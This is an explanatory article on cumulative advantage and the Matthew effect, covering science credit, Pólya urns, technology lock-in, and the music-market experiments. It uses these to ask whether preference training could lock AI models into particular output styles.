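# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect as a model of popularity lock-in in AI systems trained on user ratings

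## What are cumulative advantage and preference training?

Cumulative advantage is a process in which having more of something now raises the chance of gaining more of it later. Sociologists developed the idea in studies of science, where recognition tends to go to people who already have plenty of it. Researchers have since applied it, under the name "Matthew effect", to incomes, schooling and the popularity of songs. Preference training adjusts an AI model to produce the kinds of outputs people preferred in comparisons or ratings. Developers of chatbots and image generators use it widely.

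Cumulative advantage could arise in preference training through style, meaning a recurring feature of a model's outputs such as length, formatting, tone or stock words. If raters somewhat favour one style, training makes the model use it more, people then see it more often, and their next ratings may favour it again. Whether this happens, and whether a style that gained a lead this way could later lose it, depends on the details of both processes.

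### Credit and advantage in science

In the early 1960s the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, in research for *Scientific Elite* (1977), interviewed forty-one of the fifty-six Nobel laureates then living in the United States. They repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. Zuckerman's colleague Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named this pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: those who have will receive more, and those who have not will lose even what they have. Merton later conceded that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been listed as a co-author.

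Merton found the pattern mainly in two situations. When a famous and an unknown scientist publish together, readers remember the famous name. When two scientists make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the recognition. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), explains why these cases carry the argument: they hold the quality of the work roughly equal. Elsewhere a lopsided distribution of credit might only reflect a lopsided distribution of merit. (The same difficulty comes back with styles, since a style may win simply because people like it.)

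His 1988 example is a pair of papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist Jack Hubby wrote together and published back to back, swapping the order of their names. The paper that listed Lewontin first received about 525 citations, and the other received about 310. Lewontin was better known among the population geneticists who cited them. But one paper described a method and the other reported its results, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

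Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. In *Nobel and novice*, they sent reviewers the same finance paper and varied whose name appeared on it. 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when only the prominent author was named, 48% when no author was named, and 65% when only the little-known author was named. According to the Peer Review Congress abstract, reviewers completed 534 reports. The result strongly supports Merton's claim about credit, at least in finance, but the experiment measured only one judgment at one moment.

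Cumulative advantage also requires that credit bring resources that help to win more credit. In science, these resources are money, equipment, good students and readers' attention. Near the end of the 1968 paper, Merton treated this separately, as a general principle that operates in many systems of social rank. He pointed to six universities that awarded 22% of American doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel Prizes. Those universities could also choose the most able applicants, so the figures are consistent with the principle but don't prove it.

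In Merton's 1988 account, cumulative advantage can start from good performance "whether this be a matter of ability or of chance", so the eventual leader need not have been the best. The process also does not continue indefinitely. Merton noted that 49% of the future American laureates working in universities when they did their prize-winning research were at just five universities, and he wondered why the share was not far higher. He tentatively suggested that rich universities still have poor departments, which gives smaller rivals an opening, and that ambitious young scientists may not want to work in the shadow of their elders.

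Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, reserve "cumulative advantage" for the rise of one person's position over time and "Matthew effect" for the widening of gaps between people. They separate the terms because two people can both gain while the gap between them grows. Most writers use "Matthew effect" more loosely, for cumulative advantage in success of any kind.

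### How a model learns from preferences

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, first learns to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. By then it can write in many ways, some of which people like much more than others, and preference training adjusts how often it uses each. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure.

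Preference training begins with the model producing two answers to the same request and a person choosing between them. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that people are asked to judge answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The choice is relative, so the rater picks the better answer even when both are wrong.

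Some services ask for a thumbs up or down, and image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Developers mostly train on comparisons, but they can turn scores into comparisons by pairing a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one. The term "user ratings" is somewhat loose. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and when an app asks its users to choose between two answers, the developer may use the result for training or only to evaluate models.

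Next comes the reward, a score for each output that the developer estimates from the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that a rater chooses an answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. To fit the rule, a computer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose that bulleted answers beat plain-prose answers in 60 of 100 comparisons and that the answers differ in no other way. The best-fitting gap is then the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The 40 choices for prose make the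 gap smaller, but the fitted number doesn't show who made them or why. In practice, the scores come from a neural network called the reward model, which can also score answers that nobody has rated.

The last step moves the model toward high reward. Reward alone would be a poor guide, because the reward model is accurate only for outputs fairly similar to those that people rated. Training therefore starts from a reference model and subtracts a penalty for leaving it:

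average reward − β × (departure from the reference model)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β lets training move the model further from the reference model to increase the reward. The departure is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the new model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty also preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

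For example, if a reference model uses bullets in 30% of its answers and the trained model shifts to 60%, with the reward gap at 0.41 and everything else unchanged, average reward rises by about 0.12. The departure from the reference model is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.02, which is less than the gain in reward. With β at 1, the penalty is about 0.19, which exceeds the gain, so only a smaller shift would be worth making.

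Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of that same probability ratio and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry rule, so the comparisons train the model directly.

### From songs to styles

The case for suspecting cumulative advantage in preference training draws on an analogy with cultural markets, especially the experiments in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed some listeners how often others had downloaded each song. A style corresponds to a song, a favourable rating to a download, and the style's share of the model's outputs to the song's position in the chart.

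Appeal is how often people choose an item when they cannot see what others chose. Exposure is how often an item or style comes before people who could choose or rate it. Songs get exposure from ranking high in a chart, and styles get it from appearing in a large share of a model's outputs. But a chart also shows listeners that other people liked a song, whereas a rater comparing two answers normally sees no tally of earlier votes. The analogy between charts and preference training might hold through exposure alone, or it might need something equivalent to the visible tally.

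If it does hold, three things could follow, and they call for different evidence.

Concentration is growth in the share of outputs that use a few styles. It is the easiest to observe, because one can count styles before and after training. Shares add up to 100%, so styles cannot all gain share at once, whereas songs can all gain downloads when the total rises. Concentration does not show that luck played a role. If 60% of raters prefer bullet points regardless of others' choices, every training run may push the model toward bullet points without early accidents affecting the result.

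History dependence means that the same starting conditions can lead to different winners because of early chance events. One of Zuckerman's laureates described a man who had an idea, could find nobody to try the experiment, and later saw others do it and win the Nobel Prize. The laureate thought the man would have been famous if someone had agreed to try it at the time, but "as it is, he's a footnote." A single case can only suggest history dependence, and showing it requires several runs from the same start. That is easy enough with songs in an online experiment but expensive with large AI models. History dependence can also occur without much concentration, since chance could decide which of two styles ends up slightly ahead.

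Persistence means that a leading style keeps its lead as new choices or ratings come in. Merton suspected a similar ratchet in scientific careers, where people who have reached a certain eminence seldom fall far below it. A model's habits may not persist, because the next batch of ratings may favour different ones. A style is locked in when its dominance depended on history and ordinary new ratings no longer reverse it. A style that leads for years because nearly everyone prefers it is therefore not locked in. A developer may still be able to remove a locked-in style deliberately. Urn models, in which drawing a coloured ball adds more balls of that colour, make these distinctions precise.

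### One round or many

All three predictions depend on whether the model's new habits can affect the ratings it learns from later. In one-round training, they cannot. The developer samples answers from the reference model (30% of them bulleted in the running example), collects comparisons, and trains on that fixed set. If the finished model uses bullets 60% of the time, the extra bullets receive no further ratings. Training still counts as one round if it takes thousands of steps and the model writes new answers throughout, because the reward model scores those answers, and its scores are still based on the original comparisons.

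When training is repeated, each round changes which answers raters compare in the next. The developer takes the model that now uses bullets in 60% of its answers, samples new pairs from it, and asks people to choose again. If the model draws the two answers in each pair independently, pairs with bullets in both answers rise from 9% of the total to 36%, and pairs with plain prose in both fall from 49% to 16%. Mixed pairs, the only ones that compare bullets directly with prose, rise from 42% to 48%, but they would fall below 10% if bullets reached 95% of answers.

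Developers have practical reasons to work in rounds. Models differ in how they write, so comparisons of the current model's outputs, or a close relative's, make better training material than comparisons of another system's. Lambert describes a typical contract for paid comparisons as lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and notes that Meta's Llama 2 went through fourteen stages of data collection. Fresh batches create a feedback loop only when they contain outputs from a model that earlier batches have already changed. The choice of reference model also matters, because if the second round uses the first round's model as its new reference, the penalty holds the model near 60% bullets instead of near 30%.

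## When does an early lead become permanent?

An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with a new ball of the same colour. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw, so the urn is a very simple case of cumulative advantage. The mathematician George Pólya introduced it to model, among other things, the spread of infectious disease.

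### The Pólya urn

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls.

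After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is still equally likely. A particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever the order of the colours, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k, so an urn that has grown to 100 balls is as likely to hold 99 red balls as 50.

The share of red settles down because each new ball matters less than the last. A red draw raises red's share from 50% to 54.5% in an evenly split urn of 10 balls, but only to 50.05% in an evenly split urn of 1,000. The share also doesn't tend to drift, since a colour with 70% of the balls gets 70% of the next draws on average. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the formal result that the share always converges and that every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

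Early draws have a large effect on the final shares. In an urn that starts with one ball of each colour, a first red draw raises red's expected final share from one half to two thirds and gives red a 75% chance of finishing ahead. If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour, the same draw would raise the expected share only to about 50.2%. The leader also soon becomes unlikely to change. In *Duration and Intensity of Cumulative Advantage Competitions*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2014) derive a formula for how long the two colours go on tying. For an urn that starts with one ball of each, the chance of another tie is about 8% after 100 draws and under 1% after 10,000.

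The outcome of a Pólya urn depends on its history, and leads usually persist, but the urn doesn't reliably produce concentration. One colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls in only a fifth of runs. Pemantle notes that economists have called this random outcome "lock-in", but in many runs neither colour dominates.

A small change to the urn's rule can also remove the history dependence. In a variant that Bernard Friedman devised, each draw adds balls of both colours. Suppose it adds 1,000 of the drawn colour and one of the other. A colour with 90% of the balls then gets on average 89.9% of the new ones, slightly less than its share. Pemantle reports that the urn always returns to an even split in the end, whatever the early draws, though the return is extremely slow.

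### Reinforcement above and below proportion

In Pólya's urn, a colour with twice as many balls is twice as likely to come up. A more general urn makes the chance of drawing a colour proportional to n^γ, where n is its number of balls and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the reinforcement. If red has 90 balls and blue has 10, red gets 90% of the next draws with γ at 1. Its share falls with γ at 0.5, because it gets only 75% of the draws, and rises with γ at 2, because it gets 98.8%.

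Small differences in how strongly popularity attracts new customers lead to quite different outcomes. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* models competing products, where each new customer chooses a product with probability proportional to its current number of customers raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is below 1, the products' shares even out. If it is 1, the shares converge to a random split. If it is above 1, one product gets all but a negligible fraction of the customers.

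When γ is above 1, the losing colour eventually stops coming up at all. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) credits Rubin with an argument for this. Suppose each colour collects balls separately, and a colour with n balls receives its next one after a random time averaging 1/n^γ minutes. If the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining, the order in which balls arrive follows the same probabilities as in the urn. With γ at 2, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64 minutes, so each colour would collect infinitely many balls in a finite time. One colour does so first, when the other has only finitely many. With γ at 1, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so neither colour collects infinitely many balls in a finite time, and both keep receiving them.

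The argument also works for weights that aren't powers of n. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves that if a colour with n balls has weight F(n), one colour is certain to take over when the sum of 1/F(n) is finite, and certain not to when it is infinite. The takeover can still be slow. A formula in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* implies that, with weight n^γ, the chance that the loser collects more than n balls shrinks roughly as 1/n when γ is 2, but only as 1/n^0.1 when γ is 1.1.

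Many real processes add choices in batches rather than one at a time. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) finds that if the balls in a batch land independently, one bin still gets nearly all of them when γ is above 1. How fast the batches grow determines whether the other bins stop receiving balls. When γ equals 1, every bin keeps a non-negligible share.

### When one colour is better

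Suppose γ is 1 again, but blue now has a 20% advantage in quality, so each blue ball counts 1.2 times as much as a red one in the draw. If blue has 10% of the balls, it gets 11.8% of the next draws, and if it has 90%, it gets 91.5%. Because blue always gets more than its current share, its share tends upward, and in the long run it has nearly all the balls. A run of early luck for red delays this but doesn't prevent it.

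The delay, which Jiang, Sun and colleagues call the "struggle of the fittest", can be very long. If one colour has a 10% advantage and the urn starts with one ball of each, their lower bound implies that at least about 3% of contests will still have a tie after the first billion draws. Without cumulative advantage, when the better colour has a fixed 52.4% chance on every draw, the probability of a tie after the first 10,000 draws is close to zero. The better colour's starting number of balls matters more than its rival's, because a better colour with only one or two balls can go a very long time without being drawn. A lead that will certainly be reversed may therefore look permanent to anyone who watches for a realistic length of time.

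Above 1, quality no longer guarantees the result. A leading red keeps gaining on a better blue if

(red balls / blue balls)^(γ − 1) > blue's quality advantage

With γ at 2 and an advantage of 1.2, red's lead tends to grow once red has more than 1.2 times as many balls as blue, or about 55% of the total. With γ at 1.1, red needs more than six times as many, or 86%. At γ = 1, the left-hand side is always 1, so no lead is large enough for this to happen. Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes*, find that superior quality makes contests much shorter when γ is below 1 and much longer when it is above 1.

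| Strength of reinforcement | Colours of equal quality | One colour better |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | Shares even out | Shares settle at a split that depends on quality |
| γ equal to 1 | Shares settle at a random split | The better colour takes nearly everything, perhaps very late |
| γ above 1 | One colour takes over, and early luck decides which | One colour takes over, and it can be the worse one |

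Reinforcement alone does not imply lock-in, because a leader is locked in only if its share of new choices exceeds its current share by enough to outweigh any advantage in quality that its rivals have.

### Citations and technologies

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied proportional reinforcement to citations in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In Price's model, new papers keep appearing, and a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to one plus the number it already has, so even uncited papers can be cited. The model produces a very skewed distribution, in which a few papers collect a large share of citations, much as in real data. But van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, point out that such distributions can have other causes, such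 as small differences in an unobserved trait that produce large differences in success.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur models two technologies, A and B, that become more useful as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive in random order, some naturally preferring A and others B. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* works through the payoffs. An adopter gets 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other when nobody has adopted either, and each payoff rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of that technology. At first, everyone follows their own taste. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, and from then on everybody chooses A.

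Until that point, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. With these payoffs, it takes about 440 adopters on average for one side to get far enough ahead. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the lead as a random walk with absorbing barriers, which are limits where the walk stops for good. If technologies become less useful as more people adopt them, the barriers reflect the walk and the technologies share the market. The two cases resemble urns with γ above 1 and below 1, respectively.

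Arthur also wanted to show that the winner could be inferior. In a second example, everyone has the same payoffs. A's payoff is 10 for the first adopters and rises slowly to 19, while B's starts at 4 and rises to 31. Each newcomer looks at the current payoffs and picks A, so no one adopts B, although 100 adopters would have received 1,750 in total from B and only 1,450 from A. A wins whatever the order of arrival, so the inferior technology persists without chance or history dependence.

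Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that this result depends on adopters who can't look ahead and on technologies that nobody owns. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they argue that if people knew B would be better once enough of them had adopted it, they could choose it from the start. A company that owned B could also sell to early adopters at a loss and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history often matters. They distinguish cases where the outcome is as good as any other, cases where people could not have known at the time that another choice was better, and cases where a better and feasible alternative was known but not taken. They argue that only the last would be a market failure, and they knew of no convincing example.

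Liebowitz and Margolis's main case is video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorders arrived in 1977 with bigger cassettes and longer recording times, and outsold Betamax within months. By 1983, Betamax had 12% of the world market. Liebowitz and Margolis cite reviews that found little difference in picture quality, though many people remember Betamax as the better product. On their account, Betamax lost its early lead to a rival that buyers liked better. Puffert adds that feedback still played a part, because manufacturers and distributors backed VHS when they saw others doing so.

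The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example. Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY prevailed because typing schools happened to teach it first, and that it then shut out the superior Dvorak layout. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for a large Dvorak advantage came from dubious experiments, and they cited studies that put the advantage at 2–6%. Puffert cites an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but agrees that switching would probably cost more than it gained. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that even the origin of QWERTY was creative design, not accident. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes a laboratory study in which people chose repeatedly between competing platforms. In sixty runs, they never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a substantial head start.

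Arthur did not think the argument depended on the keyboard example. *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to Arthur, quotes his reply that the correct question is whether markets "can lock in to inferior outcomes" at all. Foresight does not always help, according to the 1989 article, because people who expect others to adopt the leading technology have one more reason to adopt it themselves. Puffert, who largely sides with Arthur and David, says they used "lock-in" to mean a stable outcome that, if it is inefficient, has no feasible remedy. On that reading, Arthur and David were not claiming that markets make the avoidable mistakes that Liebowitz and Margolis looked for and did not find.

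Puffert's best example is the small coal wagon, which British railways kept using until the middle of the twentieth century. By one estimate, larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the small wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of them were gone. The railways switched only after the government nationalised both them and the coal industry. Even in this case, nobody has calculated whether reforming the ownership rules earlier would have been worth it.

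Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about inferior products, because the best-known examples are weak. Their objection is much weaker against the claim that accidents can have lasting effects. Lock-in to something about as good as its rivals is easier to find than lock-in to something clearly worse. For example, more than half of the world's railway mileage uses a track width that the engineer George Stephenson carried over from a mining tramway, and Spain has kept a different one because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion.

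### Arbitrary head starts

Historical cases can't show what would have happened if someone else had taken the lead. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues, in *Field Experiments of Success-Breeds-Success Dynamics* (2014), therefore gave out early successes at random on four websites: the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. On Kickstarter, according to *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*, about 70% of the projects that received a donation from the experimenters later attracted others, compared with about 39% of those that did not. Because the experimenters chose the recipients at random, differences in merit can't explain the gap.

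Larger head starts added little to later success. Stony Brook University's *Study shows success breeds success* reports that greater initial success did not lead to greater later success, and *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a release from University College London, says that doubling the funding did not double the success. These results look more like γ below 1 than above it. But *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* notes that the early boost multiplied later success rates by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time, as a Pólya urn predicts. Neither pattern suggests reinforcement strong enough to make a lead irreversible, although the experiments covered only modest boosts.

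The petition result was also weaker than the others. The experimenters added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions out of 200. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 signatures, against 1.74 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the test with 400 petitions they had created, which started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 in the lowest group to 0.81 in the highest. The effect was real but tiny, with petitions gaining roughly one extra signature for every 150 they started with.

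None of these petitions had enough initial signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing a higher signature count, not the extra exposure that a successful petition normally gets. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues suggest that the count, this exposure and recruitment among friends could together produce much stronger feedback than the count alone.

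## What did the music-market experiments find?

Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Most of them could see how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song, and the rest could not. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used the site to test whether visible popularity makes success more unequal and more dependent on luck. Two later experiments on the same site tried a different audience and a false ranking.

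### Parallel worlds

The researchers took the songs from a site where bands posted their own music. They excluded bands that had toured widely or had a large online following, and neither a college radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of the remaining bands. They used 48 songs, the most that would fit legibly on one screen. Most participants came from a website popular with American teenagers.

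Each participant saw a menu of band names and song titles. Clicking on a title played the song, and the participant then rated it from one to five stars and could download it for free. Participants had to listen to a song before downloading it, and each person could add only one to its download count. The median participant listened to one song and downloaded none.

The site randomly assigned a fifth of new arrivals to an independent world, where the menu showed no download counts, and the rest to one of eight influence worlds. In an influence world, the menu showed how often earlier participants in that same world had downloaded each song. Each experiment had about 1,400 people in the independent world and about 700 in each influence world. All songs started with no downloads.

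Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter to explain why they needed several worlds. Eight publishers rejected the first book, so its success might have been an accident, but a fan can always reply that it was what readers wanted. Rerunning history would help settle the argument by showing whether the book became a hit every time, because of its own attributes, or only sometimes, partly by chance.

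The influence worlds are reruns of this kind. They had the same songs, starting counts and mix of people, so differences between them must come from chance, such as who happened to arrive early. In the first experiment, "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky got 10 downloads in one world and 40 in another, according to the data files described in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008).

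Two groups of 700 people would differ a little even if nobody could see what others had chosen. To measure this variation, the researchers randomly split the independent world into two halves of about 700 people and compared them, repeating this 1,000 times. Differences between influence worlds are evidence that visible popularity made luck matter more only if they exceed this baseline.

### How the researchers measured inequality and luck

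A song's success is its market share, m, which is its fraction of all the downloads in its world. With 48 songs, the average share is about 2.1%. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, compares the shares of every pair of songs:

G = (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all songs i and j) / (2 × S² × average share)

Here S is the number of songs. G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song has the entire market. If G is 0.5, the shares of two songs picked at random differ by about 2.1 percentage points on average, which equals the average song's share. If G is 0.2, they differ by about 0.8 points.

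Unpredictability compares the same song in different worlds. If mᵢⱼ is song i's share in world j, then

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all pairs of worlds j and k

and the overall unpredictability, U, is the average of uᵢ over all the songs. Eight worlds make 28 pairs. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another contributes a difference of 3 points for that pair.

G therefore measures concentration, and U measures history dependence when compared with the split-half baseline. Neither shows whether an early leader would have stayed ahead if more people had taken part.

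### More unequal and harder to predict

In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each participant. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song first in the influence worlds and again in a random order in the independent world. The table's figures for listening and inequality come from Salganik and Watts, and those for unpredictability come from Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*.

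| | Experiment 1 (random positions) | Experiment 2 (sorted by popularity) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the top song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini coefficient, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Unpredictability, influence worlds | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |
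| Unpredictability, independent world | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

In both experiments, all eight influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world, and success was less predictable. Sorting the songs made inequality much greater, and even the most equal world in experiment 2 was more unequal than any in experiment 1. Sorting also raised unpredictability by about half, though this increase was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Comparisons between the experiments are weaker than those within them, because the researchers ran the experiments one after the other and recruited participants from different parts of a website. About 36% of participants were female in experiment 1, compared with 74% in experiment 2.

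Sorting the list made popularity easier to notice and put popular songs where people look first. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later experiments that separated these two effects. Hogg and Lerman found that an item's position had twice the effect of social influence, and Abeliuk and colleagues found that ranking added more to unpredictability than social influence did. Much of the difference between the two music experiments may therefore come from the songs' positions. But position can't explain the result of experiment 1, where the order was random and people still chose the most downloaded song about three times as often as an average one.

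A song's success depended partly on luck and partly on its appeal, measured by its share of downloads in the independent world. Songs with high appeal rarely did badly, and songs with low appeal rarely did very well. For songs in between, almost any result was possible. The most appealing songs varied most in market share from one world to another, since they could become either huge hits or modest ones.

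Even good market research would have been of limited help in forecasting the songs' shares. Salganik and Watts calculated that, compared with guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well, knowing every song's share in the independent world reduced the error in predicting an influence world in experiment 2 by only 16%. Not all of the remaining error was due to luck. Shares in the independent world were much more even, so a forecast based on them would understate the gap between hits and flops even if it ranked every song correctly.

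### A different audience

For experiment 3, Salganik and Watts emailed people who had taken part in an unrelated study and recruited 2,930 participants, who were older and more international than the earlier ones. The site again sorted the songs by popularity, but with only two influence worlds and one independent world. The new participants gave the songs lower ratings (2.6 stars on average instead of 3.3), but those in the influence worlds listened to about twice as many songs (7.2 each instead of 3.5).

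Inequality in the influence worlds was about the same as in experiment 2. Unpredictability was again higher than in the independent world, but it seemed to be lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect this was because people sampled more songs, which made good ones less likely to go unnoticed. That is plausible, but two influence worlds give only one pair to compare, so the estimate of unpredictability is much less reliable than the earlier ones.

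A laboratory experiment with only ten songs found no evidence of social influence. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* attributes this to the short list, because participants could try every song and didn't need to rely on other people's choices. The experiment also differed in other ways, including the presence of a supervisor.

Experiment 3 had a different audience from experiment 2, and different songs became popular. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds of experiment 2, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of experiment 3. Knowing the results of an influence world in experiment 3 reduced the error in predicting the results of one in experiment 2 by just 2%.

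The researchers were cautious about applying their results to real cultural markets. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger outside the experiment because of marketing, critics and media attention. They also thought they had weakened it by offering a short list of songs, letting people take part only once and preventing them from sharing opinions. Salganik and Watts add that their 48 songs were fixed from the start, whereas new products keep entering real markets. They describe the three experiments as only three data points among all the possible experiments with this design, and they leave open how much of the success in real markets reflects appeal rather than noise.

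### False rankings

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave some participants false information about the songs' popularity. Salganik and Watts's *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports 12,207 participants, apparently including about 2,200 from experiment 3 whose choices supplied the starting download counts. One influence world began with the true counts. In two others, the researchers inverted the ranking by swapping the most popular song's count with the least popular song's, the second's with the 47th's, and so on. After that, the site added new downloads to the counts without further manipulation.

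For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Songs that had gained from the swap attracted more downloads, and those that had lost from it attracted fewer. But the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order, partly because the best songs eventually recovered.

The false ranking also reduced the total number of downloads. Salganik's figures give an average of 1.44 downloads per person in the world with true counts and 1.09 in the inverted worlds, a drop of about 24%. People in the independent world, who had no information about popularity, downloaded 1.27 songs each. If downloads are a fair measure of how much people liked what they found, the false ranking was worse than giving people no information about popularity.

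### What people heard and what they liked

Popularity could increase a song's downloads by leading more people to click on it, or by making people who have already heard it more willing to download it. Krumme and colleagues reanalysed experiments 1 and 2 and concluded that popularity works only in the first way.

In their model, the chance that a listener samples song i is proportional to

positionᵢ × (α × titleᵢ + downloadsᵢ)

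The first factor reflects how often people click on a song in that position on the screen. "Title" is how attractive the song's name is, measured by its share of listens in the independent world, and α sets how much titles matter compared with download counts. Once someone has sampled the song, the chance of a download is fixed regardless of the song's popularity. The model is a kind of Pólya urn in which each download makes later listens more likely.

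The best-fitting α was 900 for experiment 1 and 200 for experiment 2. The title scores add up to 1, so download counts start to outweigh titles when total downloads pass α. Each world had about 1,000 downloads by the end, so this happened late in experiment 1 but early in experiment 2. In experiment 2, the simulated markets closely matched the real ones, with a Gini coefficient of 0.52 (real: 0.51) and unpredictability of 1.2 points (real: 1.3). In experiment 1, the simulated markets were somewhat more unequal than the real ones, with a Gini coefficient of 0.40 (real: 0.35).

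The good fit shows that popularity could have produced these results without affecting what people thought of the songs they heard. It doesn't rule out such an effect. Krumme and colleagues also found that, in the independent world of experiment 2, how often people clicked on a song was unrelated to how often listeners downloaded it. But nobody in that world could see download counts, so this finding can't show whether seeing them would have changed what anyone thought of a song.

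A better check is to compare how often a listen led to a download with and without visible counts. Salganik's data files give these rates:

| Experiment | Influence worlds | Independent world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| 4, true ranking | 20.1% | 16.9% |
| 4, inverted ranking | 17.6% and 17.1% | 16.9% |

Salganik and Watts reported 0.377 downloads per listen for the independent world of experiment 2, but their counts, 2,192 downloads from 5,643 listens, give 0.388. This correction cuts the gap from 2.4 percentage points to 1.3. If each listen counts as a separate observation, the gaps in experiments 1 and 2 are small enough to be chance, while the gap in experiment 3 is about ten times its standard error. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap in experiment 3 unless a few heavy downloaders distorted the figures.

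A real gap could still arise without any effect on people's opinions, because the two groups heard different songs. Suppose that 30% of listeners download one song and 10% download another. If both songs get equally many listens, the overall rate is 20%. If the first song gets three quarters of the listens, the rate rises to 25%, even though opinions of both songs are unchanged. Visible counts led people to songs that earlier listeners had liked, so Krumme and colleagues' account also implies a higher download rate in the influence worlds.

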